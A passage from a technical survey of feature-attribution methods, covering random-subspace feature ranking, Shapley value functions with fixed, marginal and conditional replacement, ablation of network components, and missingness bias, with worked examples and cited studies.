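For an error of ε, this takes a number of calls proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε. Sampling random contexts takes a number proportional to 1/ε², so this method needs far fewer calls when high accuracy is required. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, in their model of the problem, no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it includes the gradients and higher derivatives.

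The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which requires that the higher-order effects of turning the dials die away quickly. Whether it holds depends on how a token is faded out, which here means gradually masking other tokens' attention to it. Tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, were consistent with the condition. If it fails, the estimates could be off by more than ε without any warning from the algorithm.

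Liaw and colleagues still estimate the leave-one-out effect, so each copy of a duplicated fact would score zero even if the estimate were perfect.

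## Ranking features by training networks on random subsets

Shapley sampling and random ablation both run one trained network on altered inputs. Random-subspace ranking instead trains many new models, each on a random subset of the features, and scores each feature by how well the models that included it performed. This method needs no replacement values for missing features, because each model learns to work without them. But the scores describe these new models rather than the network to be explained.

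### From better predictions to rankings

Training on random subsets of features began as a way to make predictions more accurate. A decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of tests on its features, tends to overfit if it grows until it makes no mistakes on its training data. In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, Ho (1998) grew up to 100 trees, each using only its own random half of the features, and combined their votes. On four public data sets with 9 to 180 features, these forests were more accurate than single trees on test data.

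*Random subspace method for multivariate feature selection* (Lai, Reinders and Wessels, 2006) uses random subspaces to choose features when there are many features and few samples. In that setting, scoring features one at a time is quick but ignores how they depend on each other, while searching through combinations overfits and takes a lot of compute. Small random subsets are a compromise. The procedure repeatedly draws a subset, trains a model on it, and credits the features in it. Versions of it differ mainly in how they assign the credit.

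### Crediting a feature with its own gain

For linear regression, Mielniczuk and Teisseyre (2014), in *Using random subspace method for prediction and variable importance assessment*, credit each variable with its squared t-statistic. (The t-statistic is the variable's coefficient divided by its standard error.) They divide this by the number of observations minus the number of variables in the model, then average over all the models that contained the variable. They chose this score because of an identity. If R²(m) is the share of the outcome's variance that model m explains, then for a variable i in m

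t² / (observations − variables) = [ R²(m) − R²(m without i) ] / [ 1 − R²(m) ]

The numerator is a marginal effect, where v(S) is now the fit of a model trained on S. The denominator is the share of variance the model leaves unexplained, so the same gain scores higher in a better model. A gain of 0.05 scores 0.5 in a model that explains 90% of the variance, but 0.1 in one that explains 50%.

In one simulation, Mielniczuk and Teisseyre ranked 1,000 variables, three of them relevant, using 200 observations and 1,000 random subsets of 50 variables. The ranking was correct in every run when the variables were independent, and in 56% of runs when neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.8.

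An older score, lmg, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980, uses the gain in R² alone. It adds the variables to a regression in every possible order, refits the model at each step, and averages the increase in R² from each variable, so it is a Shapley value over retrained models. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, recount how several fields reinvented it under names such as "hierarchical partitioning" and "dominance analysis". They suspect that people ignored the original because it needed too much computing, as even ten variables require 1,024 regressions.

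Unlike the squared-t score, lmg leaves out the quality of the model. It also gives every context size equal weight, whereas Mielniczuk and Teisseyre fix the subset size, so all their contexts are the same size.

A variable with a coefficient of zero in the full regression can still get a share under lmg. Grömping works out the case of two variables in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*. If only one has a non-zero coefficient and their correlation is 0.8, the other receives half of 0.8², or 32%, of the explained variance. Grömping defends this for causal questions, because the variable with the zero coefficient might influence the outcome through the other variable, and a share of zero would hide that influence. If the causation between the two variables runs the other way, a share of zero would make more sense, but the direction can't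 be determined from the regression.

### How an irrelevant variable can come first

Mielniczuk and Teisseyre give an example where the ranking goes wrong. The outcome is X1 + X2 + X3 plus noise, and a fourth variable, Z, does not affect it. All the variables and the noise have variance 1. Z has correlation 0.8 with each of X1, X2 and X3, which have correlation a with each other.

Suppose a random draw selects X1 and Z. In a model with two variables, the one more strongly correlated with the outcome gets the larger squared t, given enough data. The covariance of X1 with the outcome is 1 + 2a, because X1 has covariance 1 with itself and a with each of X2 and X3. The covariance of Z with the outcome is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. So Z ranks above X1 whenever a is below 0.7, because X2 and X3 are missing from the model and Z is a better stand-in for them than X1 is.

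One might hope that averaging over subsets repairs this, since Z scores zero once all three relevant variables are present. It helps, but not always enough. For a = 0.6, the formulas give these scores with unlimited data:

| Score | Each relevant variable | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled squared t, model with one relevant variable and Z | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Scaled squared t, averaged over all two-variable models | 0.57 | 0.70 |
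| lmg | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Scaled squared t, model with all four variables | 0.35 | 0 |

Averaging over all the pairs lowers the crossover from 0.7 to about 0.63. At 0.6, even lmg, which includes the full model among its contexts, ranks Z first. These averages measure how useful a variable is when the others may be missing, and Z is the most useful single variable in that situation, so its rank is not due to sampling error. A regression fitted to all four variables would not use Z.

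### Random Brains

Embrechts, Santos and Linton (2013), in *Random Brains*, applied the method to neural networks. They trained 200 networks, each on a random half of the features, and measured how well each one predicted held-out data. Their error measure, Q², is the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the outcomes, so 1 − Q² is the R² on those data. They added each network's 1 − Q² to the tally of every feature in its subset.

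They compared this with sensitivity analysis, which scores a feature by how much a trained network's output moves when the feature's value changes. For each method, they kept the top features, trained a new network on those and tested it. On the Friedman data, an artificial problem with five relevant and five irrelevant inputs, both methods picked the right five, and Q² fell from 0.093 with all ten inputs to 0.055. The results on two of the real data sets were much worse for Random Brains (accuracy here is the average over the two classes):

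| Data | Features kept | Random Brains | Sensitivity analysis | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukemia (7,129 genes) | 100 | 82.1% | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Leukemia | 30 | 71.4% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Advertising (1,558 features) | 100 | 80.7% | 95.0% | 96.3% |

Sensitivity analysis did slightly better on two of the other three data sets, and Random Brains did better on the third, a cancer data set with 10,000 features.

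The leukemia result is unsurprising because each network had about 3,560 genes, so one gene could hardly change its performance. The tally, as Embrechts and colleagues describe it, is also a total, not an average, so being drawn more often raises a gene's score. A gene appears in 100 of the 200 networks on average, but about 100 of the 7,129 genes will appear in 116 or more by chance. A gene with an average number of draws would have to make its networks about 16% better to match their totals. Dividing each gene's total by its number of draws would remove this problem, and Embrechts and colleagues list scaling the tally as future work.

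### What credit for a whole subset compares

Even with the totals divided, the credit in Random Brains isn't an average marginal effect. The procedure never compares a subset with the same subset minus one feature. If every subset has k of the n features, then with unlimited draws

credit(i) − credit(j) = (n − k)/(n − 1) × average of [ v(S with i) − v(S with j) ]

where v is the performance of a network trained on the set, and the average runs over all sets S of k − 1 features that lack both i and j. So a feature competes with whatever would have taken its place. This is the same swap comparison that COAR makes when every mask ablates the same number of components.

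Suppose that, with the loan features from earlier, networks trained on either salary figure alone reach an R² of 0.60, and a network trained on the guarantor alone reaches 0.20. Both salary figures together still give 0.60, while one salary figure with the guarantor gives 0.65, as do all three features. If every subset has two features, each salary figure gets an average credit of 0.625 and the guarantor gets 0.65. The guarantor gets more credit because the only subset without it contains two copies of the same information. The Shapley values of the same networks are 0.275 for each salary figure and 0.10 for the guarantor. Mielniczuk and Teisseyre's formula, which does subtract the fit without the feature, gives each salary figure 0.64 and the guarantor 0.14 on the same two-feature subsets.

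The credit has no natural zero either. If all the features are useless, or if all are equally useful, every feature gets the same credit.

### Subsets that miss the signal

Small subsets avoid the crowding in the leukemia data but may contain no relevant features. In *Random Subspace with Trees for Feature Selection Under Memory Constraints*, Sutera, Châtel and colleagues (2017) consider 10,000 features, of which 10 are relevant. With subsets of 50, about 95% of the trees are trained only on irrelevant features. Features that matter only in combination are even harder to find because they must appear in the same subset, which happens about once in 41,000 draws for any two particular features. Sutera and colleagues therefore reserve part of each new subset for features that earlier trees found useful.

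*RaSE* (Tian and Feng, 2020) draws the subsets in batches, keeps only the best subset from each batch, and ranks features by how often they appear in the subsets kept. They too show that with many features, a batch must be very large to be sure of containing a subset with all the relevant features, and they too recommend repeating the process, each time favouring features that did well in earlier rounds.

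Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, train an ensemble of models on random subsets of both the observations and the features. A feature's importance is the prediction error of the models that lack it, averaged together, minus the error of the whole ensemble. This takes no further training, because the models without the feature already exist. But in their example with 500 features, each model used only 12% of them, and errors from sampling each feature too rarely could hide the signal. They therefore update the sampling in rounds, drawing promising features more often, up to a probability of 0.8. This finds relevant features faster, but it also changes what the score averages over, because a feature's contexts include more of the other strong features in later rounds.

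### What retraining reveals and what it leaves out

Retraining avoids giving any model off-distribution inputs. Ho describes the unselected features as fixed at a constant, such as zero. Those zeros could badly mislead a network that had not been trained on them, but Ho's trees were. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) recommends retraining for this reason. It says that analysing a trained model shows which features that model relies on, while retraining shows how much performance would drop if a feature were unavailable. With the ten or so features typical in that field, training one extra model per feature is practical. Covert and colleagues think separate models should best approximate predictions from the remaining features alone, but point out that the approach can't scale to data with many features.

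Removing one feature at a time can miss important features even if the network is retrained after each removal, just as it can with ablation. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) notes that two perfectly correlated features would both look unimportant, however predictive they are, because a model retrained without one would use the other. Averaging over subsets is therefore still necessary with retraining.

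The larger problem is that the calculation leaves out the original network. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) makes this point about methods that train a model for each subset, including an early version of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method. The predictions these methods use for partial inputs are "not based on" the model trained with all the features. Two loan networks could make identical predictions on every real application even if one read only the salary reported by the applicant and the other only the salary reported by the employer. Ablation would tell them apart, but retraining would give both the same scores because it uses only the data and the training procedure.

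Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, work out when importance in the population and importance to a fitted model coincide. Population importance is the increase in error when the best possible predictor loses a feature. For squared error, the fitted importance exceeds it by exactly

(squared distance of the fitted reduced model from the best reduced predictor) − (squared distance of the fitted full model from the best full predictor)

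So the two measures agree when both fitted models are close to the best possible. In an analysis of how HIV strains resist an antibody, both measures placed the same three groups of features near the top. But Zhao and Williamson's fitted model is an ensemble like Liu and Zheng's, and its reduced version consists of models trained without the feature. Their result therefore doesn't show that ablating a single network would give the same answer, even if that network predicted almost perfectly, since both loan networks could be optimal.

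Retraining is also poorly suited to studying components. Filter 112 in one network may not do the same job as filter 112 in a newly trained one, so a ranking of filters across many new networks would mean little. Retraining makes more sense for large blocks whose position in the architecture partly determines what they do.

### How far ablation and retraining disagree

In *Beyond receptive fields* (August 2026), Tian measured the disagreement for blocks of this kind. A network with a stack of nine convolutional blocks had to label each of 4,096 positions along a chromosome by which of two populations it came from. The first block covers 9 neighbouring positions, and all nine together cover 2,049. Tian removed the eight long-range blocks in two ways, by deleting them from the trained network and by training a new network without them.

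On simulated chromosomes, deletion lowered accuracy by 0.351, but the new network was only 0.042 less accurate than the full one, a ratio of 8.3. On real human sequences, the losses were 0.292 and 0.018, a ratio of 16.1. An odd replacement value can't explain the larger losses from deletion, because each block adds its output to a running signal and deleting the block only removes that addition.

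Tian traces the gap to the normalization layers, which rescale each value using a mean and a spread. In this network, they computed those statistics over the whole sequence, so every position received a rough summary of all the others. Neighbouring positions usually share a label, and often the entire sequence does, so the summary provided nearly all the context the task required. Deleting blocks also removed their normalization layers, and the remaining weights couldn't get the summary any other way. But a network trained with only the first block learned to get it from the normalization layers it had.

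To test this, Tian changed only how the network computed those statistics and compared the two losses again, at one level of difficulty:

| Normalization | Loss by ablation | Loss by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.374 | 1.1 |
| Separately at each position | 0.437 | 0.374 | 1.2 |
| Constants stored from training | 0.466 | 0.369 | 1.3 |
| Along the sequence | 0.417 | 0.042 | 9.8 |
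| Along the sequence, in groups of channels | 0.410 | 0.045 | 9.1 |

Ablation gives nearly the same loss in every row, so the losses alone don't show that the long-range blocks were necessary for the task in the first three networks and almost unnecessary in the last two.

The methods can also show different trends. When only the longest-range blocks were removed, the share of above-chance accuracy that remained after ablation fell from 0.79 on the easiest version of the task to 0.28 on the hardest. With retraining, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90. An analyst using ablation would conclude that harder problems need the long-range blocks much more than easier ones do.

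Tian prefers retraining when it is feasible and the removed part carries a shared path like this one, but also accepts that the methods measure different things. The loss of 0.351 correctly describes the trained network, which does fail without those blocks, but it is a poor guide to whether a designer should include them. The experiment shows that the gap can be large even when the ablation needs no replacement value. It used three training runs per setting and removed one fixed group of blocks, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be after averaging over random contexts.

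## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

Ablating a feature in an existing network requires a replacement value, while retraining the network without the feature does not. For input features, the main options differ in how consistent the replacement must be with the remaining features.

### Three value functions

Let f be the network, x the input to explain, x_S the values in x of the features in S, and "rest" the features outside S. The simplest rule takes every replacement from one fixed baseline x′, such as a black image or an empty form:

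v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)

Each set then takes a single run of the network. The loan table works this way, with an empty application as the baseline. But a feature whose value equals its baseline always scores zero, because restoring it changes nothing. With a black baseline, for example, a black region of an image gets no credit.

Marginal replacement uses random inputs from the data instead of a single baseline:

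v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), where X is a random input from the data

To estimate this, one might draw 100 training examples, copy their values for the missing features, run the network on the 100 hybrids and average the outputs. The draws ignore x_S, so a hybrid may combine one person's age with another's forty years of work experience. Conditional replacement allows only draws that fit:

v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs X from the data with X_S = x_S

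If S contains only the salary, this is the network's average score for people with that salary. Computing this average for every set S requires the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones, which we rarely know.

Papers also call the marginal version interventional or off-manifold, and the conditional version observational or on-manifold. (The manifold is the region of input space where real data lie.) The two agree when the features are independent, because knowing x_S then doesn't change the distribution of the other features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but assumed independence in order to compute it, so KernelSHAP normally returns marginal scores. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) treated these scores as an approximation that can be very inaccurate, and tried to improve it. Janzing,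 Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) disagreed in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, arguing that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal average in the first place.

### Outputs that no real input can reach

Suppose that every real loan application contains at least one of the two salary figures, A or B. Then v(C) = 2, the output for a guarantor with no salary on file, describes an application that nobody submits. Now change that output to 8 and leave the other seven alone. The altered network gives every real applicant the same score as before, and on every real application a guarantor still lowers the score by 1. But the Shapley values change:

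| Feature | Fixed baseline, v(C) = 2 | Fixed baseline, v(C) = 8 | Conditional, either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

C's effect in the empty context rises from 2 to 8, enough to give C a clearly positive score. A's effect beside C falls from 3 to −3.

The conditional column assumes that half of real applications have a guarantor, independently of the salary figures. Real applications then score 6 without a guarantor and 5 with one, or 5.5 on average. Learning that a salary figure is on file leaves the average at 5.5, and learning that there is a guarantor lowers it to 5, whatever else is known. The calculation never uses the impossible application, so changing its output can't affect the values in this column.

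The zeros for A and B are a drawback of this approach. The network's score would collapse without any salary figure, but the conditional average can't show this because every applicant has one.

Marginal replacement can create impossible applications here, but only for some applicants. For this applicant, who has both figures and a guarantor, it gives the same scores as conditional replacement, because whenever it drops both salary figures, it copies both from one real application, so at least one is present. But if an applicant has a guarantor and only the employer's figure, keeping A means keeping "none on file". If the value copied for B then comes from someone without an employer's figure, the resulting application has neither figure. If a third of applications contain only A, a third only B and a third both, changing the output for that impossible application from 2 to 8 moves B's marginal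 Shapley value from 0.58 to −0.25.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, produced the same effect in a network trained to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex, and the new version made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. The new version's marginal score for sex was zero, but the two versions had similar conditional scores. A network can infer sex from other columns, so a marginal score of zero shows only that it ignores the sex column, not that its decisions don't depend on sex.

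### Credit for a feature the network never reads

Conditional replacement has the opposite problem. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, let x2 be an exact copy of x1 in all the data, and let both have mean 0. At the input (1, 1), the two value functions are:

| Features kept | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal Shapley values are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The conditional values are 0.5 for each, because x2 = 1 implies that x1 = 1 and hence that the output is 1. So x2 gets half the credit although the network never uses it.

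The property that a feature with no effect scores zero concerns effects on v, as Janzing and colleagues explain using a binary version of the example. The conditional v depends on x2 even though f doesn't, so x2 can have a nonzero score without violating the property.

Weaker correlations move less credit between features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the linear model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations. If x2 and x3 have correlation ρ and x1 is independent of both, the conditional scores work out as 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. The last two both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

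Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then scored body mass index along with these features, although it was not an input to the model. Its marginal score was zero, but its conditional score was substantial, and the scores of the other features shrank. A conditional score therefore depends partly on which features the analyst chooses to include in the explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help reveal when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its designers deliberately left out.

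### The case for each side

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal replacement by distinguishing an applicant's real features from the numbers typed into the algorithm. Changing the typed salary doesn't change the applicant's age, so to find the effect of the typed salary, one should set it and average over the usual distribution of the other fields. This marginal average assumes only that the typed numbers cause the output, so it doesn't require knowing how salary and age affect each other in the world. In their view, the conditional average confuses setting a value with observing it.

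Aas and colleagues want v(S) to be a good guess at the prediction when only the features in S are known, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. Frye and colleagues add that many formulas can agree on every possible real input. They think an explanation shouldn't depend on which of these formulas training found.

Of the two loan networks described earlier, one reads only the applicant's salary figure and the other reads only the employer's. If the figures always agree, conditional scores are identical for both networks, but marginal scores differ. That difference matters to someone who wants to know how a typing error in the employer's letter would affect a decision, but not to someone who only wants to know how decisions vary with salary.

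Conditional scores can come close to the results of retraining. Frye and colleagues show that for a perfect model of the data, conditional scores measure how well each feature predicts the outcome. In one test, they trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs, and the scores from retraining agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. This agreement supports the estimates, but it also suggests that a good model's conditional scores reflect the data more than the model's inner workings.

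Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they report one test that favors marginal scores and one that favors conditional scores. In the first, a logistic regression predicted loan defaults, and they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values one at a time, up to ten. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional ranking. In the second, they took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated each patient's response to a drug as a sum of 40 genes out of 1,000. They then fitted a sparse linear model, and ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores.

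Each test was well suited to the method that won it. Marginal scores describe exactly the intervention of overwriting one field and leaving the rest alone, though a real applicant who pays off a debt will probably change several fields at once. In the gene test, the correct answer was a fact about the data, and the sparse model had picked arbitrarily among correlated genes. Chen and colleagues found that training with a different penalty, which makes the model itself spread its weight over correlated genes, also accounted for those correlations, so the flaw was arguably in the model and not in the marginal scores.

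Sundararajan and Najmi concluded from the variety of methods that the claim of uniqueness is meaningless for explaining models, because Shapley's theorem gives a unique formula only for a given v. They favour a fixed baseline. One of their objections to averaging over baselines is that for f = x1 + x2 at the input (2, 2), the two features get different scores if their averages differ, even though f depends on both in the same way. Janzing and colleagues think the scores should differ, because the value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual.

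*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) extends intervention from the numbers typed into the model to the real features, where setting one feature also changes whatever it causes. In the copied-feature example, x2 would get half the credit if x2 causes x1, but none if x1 causes x2 or if something else causes both. This approach is probably closest to what many people mean by an explanation, but it requires causal knowledge that they often don't have.

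*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work and standard in the most common software. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, accepts that neither version is better in general, since they estimate different quantities, but argues that conditional scores are the relevant ones for identifying which features carry information about the prediction.

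### Estimating the conditional average

The obvious way to estimate conditional scores is to average the network's output over training examples that match x on the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show how this fails with continuous data. If each of x's values occurs nowhere else in the data, then x matches only itself, so v(S) = f(x) for every set except the empty one. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same score. In their diabetes example, adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would make all ten scores identical. Allowing approximate matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

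*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) divides the alternatives into two groups. Monte Carlo methods model the data, use that model to draw plausible values for the missing features, and average the network's outputs. Regression methods instead train a model to predict the network's output f(x) from the retained features x_S alone, which works because the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional average. These methods can use a separate regression for each set S or a single one, called a surrogate, for all sets.

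In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) found problems with both Monte Carlo sampling and the surrogate. Monte Carlo takes about 10 to 100 runs of the network for each set of kept features, and the generative model that Frye and colleagues used can produce samples that don't preserve the kept values. Yeh, Lee and colleagues also prove that the surrogate that best fits a finite training set is the exact-matching estimate, so it has the same faults. A flexible surrogate could therefore get worse as it fits its training data better, though strong regularisation may prevent this.

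Separate regressions tend to be more accurate but used to take too long with deep networks. Olsen and Christensen avoid the training by using TabPFN, a transformer already trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets, which takes a table of examples as context and predicts new rows straight away. It was the most accurate method in most of their tests and only slightly behind in the rest, and it ran in a fraction of the time. In one simulation with eight normally distributed features, methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution did better, but they were much less accurate on data with a different distribution. Even eight features require 254 conditional averages, so larger problems still require sampling the feature sets.

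In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) tested replacement rules on three types of neural network. They trained each type on five kinds of synthetic movement data for which they could calculate marginal and conditional replacements exactly. Learned generative replacements improved the scores only when the generative model was accurate. How the analyst grouped the inputs into features, for instance by body joint, time window or both, mattered more than the replacement rule.

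To compute v(S), Papillon and colleagues average the replacement values and run the network once, whereas the definitions above run the network on each replacement and average the outputs. For f(x) = x², with x equally likely to be 1 or −1, averaging the inputs gives 0 and averaging the outputs gives 1. An average of several realistic poses may also be a pose that no body could hold. So their results are good evidence about averaged replacements, but weaker evidence about conditional Shapley values as others define them.

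Gnasso adds error bars to a score that measures a feature's importance across all inputs. In a simulation with 500 observations, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of repetitions, depending on the feature. The five features in that simulation were independent, so conditional and marginal replacement would have given the same scores. When features are dependent, the intervals are trustworthy only if the assumed form of dependence is about right. Otherwise, the intervals converge around the wrong value as the amount of data grows.

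### Compromises

Some value functions try to intervene on the inputs while staying near the data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap, which draws replacements as marginal replacement does but discards hybrids that fall outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest) over draws for which (x_S, X_rest) lies in Z

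Z can be the set of points where the data density exceeds a threshold ε. In practice, a classifier that separates realistic inputs from unrealistic ones can replace Z, and the average then weights each hybrid by the classifier's output.

In the loan example, if Z includes only applications that contain a salary figure, altering v(C) has no effect. How ManifoldShap treats an unused feature depends on Z. Take f = x1 again, with x1 and x2 each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and suppose they match in 90% of the data. At (1, 1), the marginal scores for x1 and x2 are 1 and 0, and the conditional scores are 0.6 and 0.4. ManifoldShap gives 1 and 0 if Z includes the mismatched inputs. If Z excludes them, it gives 0.5 and 0.5, which credits the unused x2 more than conditional replacement does. ManifoldShap works well when features are correlated but the data still cover most combinations. When two features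 are nearly duplicates, someone still has to decide whether a mismatch counts as realistic.

Taufiq and colleagues prove that if the difference between two networks, multiplied by the data density, is at most δ, then their ManifoldShap value functions differ by at most δ/ε, where ε is the threshold. Raising the threshold strengthens this guarantee but leaves fewer hybrids to average. Conditional averages have no such guarantee. If x has a rare value, conditioning on it can put most of the weight on inputs that hardly ever occur, where the network may be unreliable.

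Yeh and colleagues use a fixed baseline x′ and define v as the network's output at the hybrid input multiplied by that input's density, p(x_S, x′_rest), so impossible hybrids contribute nothing. Taufiq and colleagues object that the scores then explain f × p instead of f. Their counterexample is f = exp(x1²/2), with x1 and x2 independent standard normal variables. Multiplying f by the density cancels x1 completely, so x1 scores zero when the method averages over random baselines, even though it is the only feature f uses. I find this objection decisive if the goal is to explain the network's output itself.

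### What analysts find useful

None of these arguments shows which version helps the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value with 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. Participants saw a risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of feature scores, then decided whether the case was risky.

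No version measurably improved accuracy, but some changed how the participants felt about their decisions. Conditional scores raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, which is worrying without a measurable gain in accuracy. The version that participants rated clearest draws each missing feature separately from the data, so the replacements may not fit together. It breaks more of the dependence between features than any other version that draws on the data, so a version's clarity doesn't show that the network was run on realistic inputs.

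The accuracy estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest benefits. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also used logistic regression and an ensemble of trees, not neural networks, and caution that results may differ for images and text.

### Replacing the parts of a network

The same choice arises when ablating a network's components. Zero ablation and mean ablation replace a component's output with a fixed baseline, either zero or the component's average output. Resampling ablation copies the output from a randomly chosen input, as marginal replacement does with a feature's value. Someone ablating several components can copy all their outputs from one input, which keeps them consistent with each other, or copy each from a different input.

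Conditional replacement rarely makes sense inside a network. The activations in earlier layers usually determine a component's output exactly, so sampling an output conditional on those activations would return the original output. The nearest equivalent is counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. It works only for tasks where someone can construct such prompts.

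Zero and mean ablation can both put a component in a state that never occurs. If its outputs lie on a ring, for example, their mean is in the empty middle. Training doesn't directly shape the network's response to that value, so ablation can make an irrelevant component look useful or harmful. Suppose the network gives slightly higher answers when such a component is fixed at its mean. Mean ablation then increases the error on inputs where the network's answer was already too high, which makes the component look useful, and reduces the error where the answer was too low, which makes it look harmful.

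Replacing a component's output with a constant can also activate a backup. Suppose a network has learned to use component M3 whenever M2 outputs zero, as it might if training randomly switched components off. Setting M2 to zero then does little damage, so M2 seems unused even though the network normally relies on it. A value copied from another input doesn't make M2 look switched off, so M3 stays inactive and the damage is visible.

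The choice between zero and mean can decide which component gets the credit. One example comes from Gemma 2, Google's open language model, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few "latents" out of thousands. One latent in layer 12 responds when a recently seen word appears again. Ablating attention heads in that layer one at a time changes its activation as follows:

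| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 appears to be the main source of the latent's activity. Under mean ablation, head 2 has the largest effect, in the opposite direction, and no head seems to drive the latent.

The mean is a more natural replacement than zero, but the means here came from the same prompts as the test, all of which contained a repeated word. If head 3 signals repetition in roughly the same way every time, its mean still carries that signal, and mean ablation would miss its contribution. These figures come from one layer of one model, and they don't settle which answer is right. Resampling from prompts without repetition would be a useful test.

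Li and Janson's optimal ablation, the least damaging constant mentioned earlier, is an attempt to choose the value on principle. For a component of a network M, it uses the constant

a* = the value a that minimises the average loss between M with the component set to a and the intact M

The search starts from the component's mean and improves it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, each at least as damaging as a*, so the mixture must be too. All such rules delete the same information, so any extra damage is spoofing. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson compared the rules across attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them:

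| Rule | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this rule's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, resampling did over five times as much damage as the optimal constant, and the mean did three times as much. Resampling uses only values that the component actually produces, but it spoofs more than the mean does on this task. A copied value may be realistic on its own and still give later layers false information about who the sentence is about.

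Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing completely, because every available constant may carry some misleading information. It is also hard to combine with averages over random contexts. The best constant for a filter in the intact network may not be the best one when hundreds of other filters are missing, and running a new search for each of the 50,000 masks that COAR used on its smallest network is impractical. Reusing the constants from single ablations is feasible, but they are no longer guaranteed to do the least damage in most of the contexts in the average.

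## Measuring and reducing the distortion that ablation causes

No replacement value suits every context, so anyone who averages over random contexts needs to know how much the chosen replacement rule distorts the network's outputs. For a classifier, a quick check is to compare how often it predicts each class on a sample of real inputs and on randomly ablated copies of them.

### Missingness bias

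Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the name missingness bias to the systematic shift in predictions that comes from the ablation itself and not from the information it removes. Let p(c) be the share of clean inputs for which the network predicts class c, and q(c) the share of ablated inputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

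missingness bias = sum, over all classes c, of q(c) × ln[ q(c) / p(c) ]

Suppose a network classifies 500 of 1,000 clean brain scans as tumor and 500 as healthy. When a random half of each scan is blacked out, it classifies 100 as tumor and 900 as healthy. Its missingness bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37. The bias would be 0 if the shares had not changed, and 0.69 if the network had classified every ablated scan as healthy.

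The measure is easy to compute but crude. If ablation made the network classify every tumor as healthy and every healthy scan as a tumor, the shares would still match and the bias would be 0. A fall in confidence from 95% to 55% doesn't change the measure either, because the predicted class stays the same. The measure also penalises some correct behavior. If 70% of scans are healthy, the best prediction for a blank scan is "healthy", but a network that always predicted this for blank scans would score ln(1/0.7) = 0.36. So a high value is a reason to examine the network's predictions, but a low value doesn't show that they are right.

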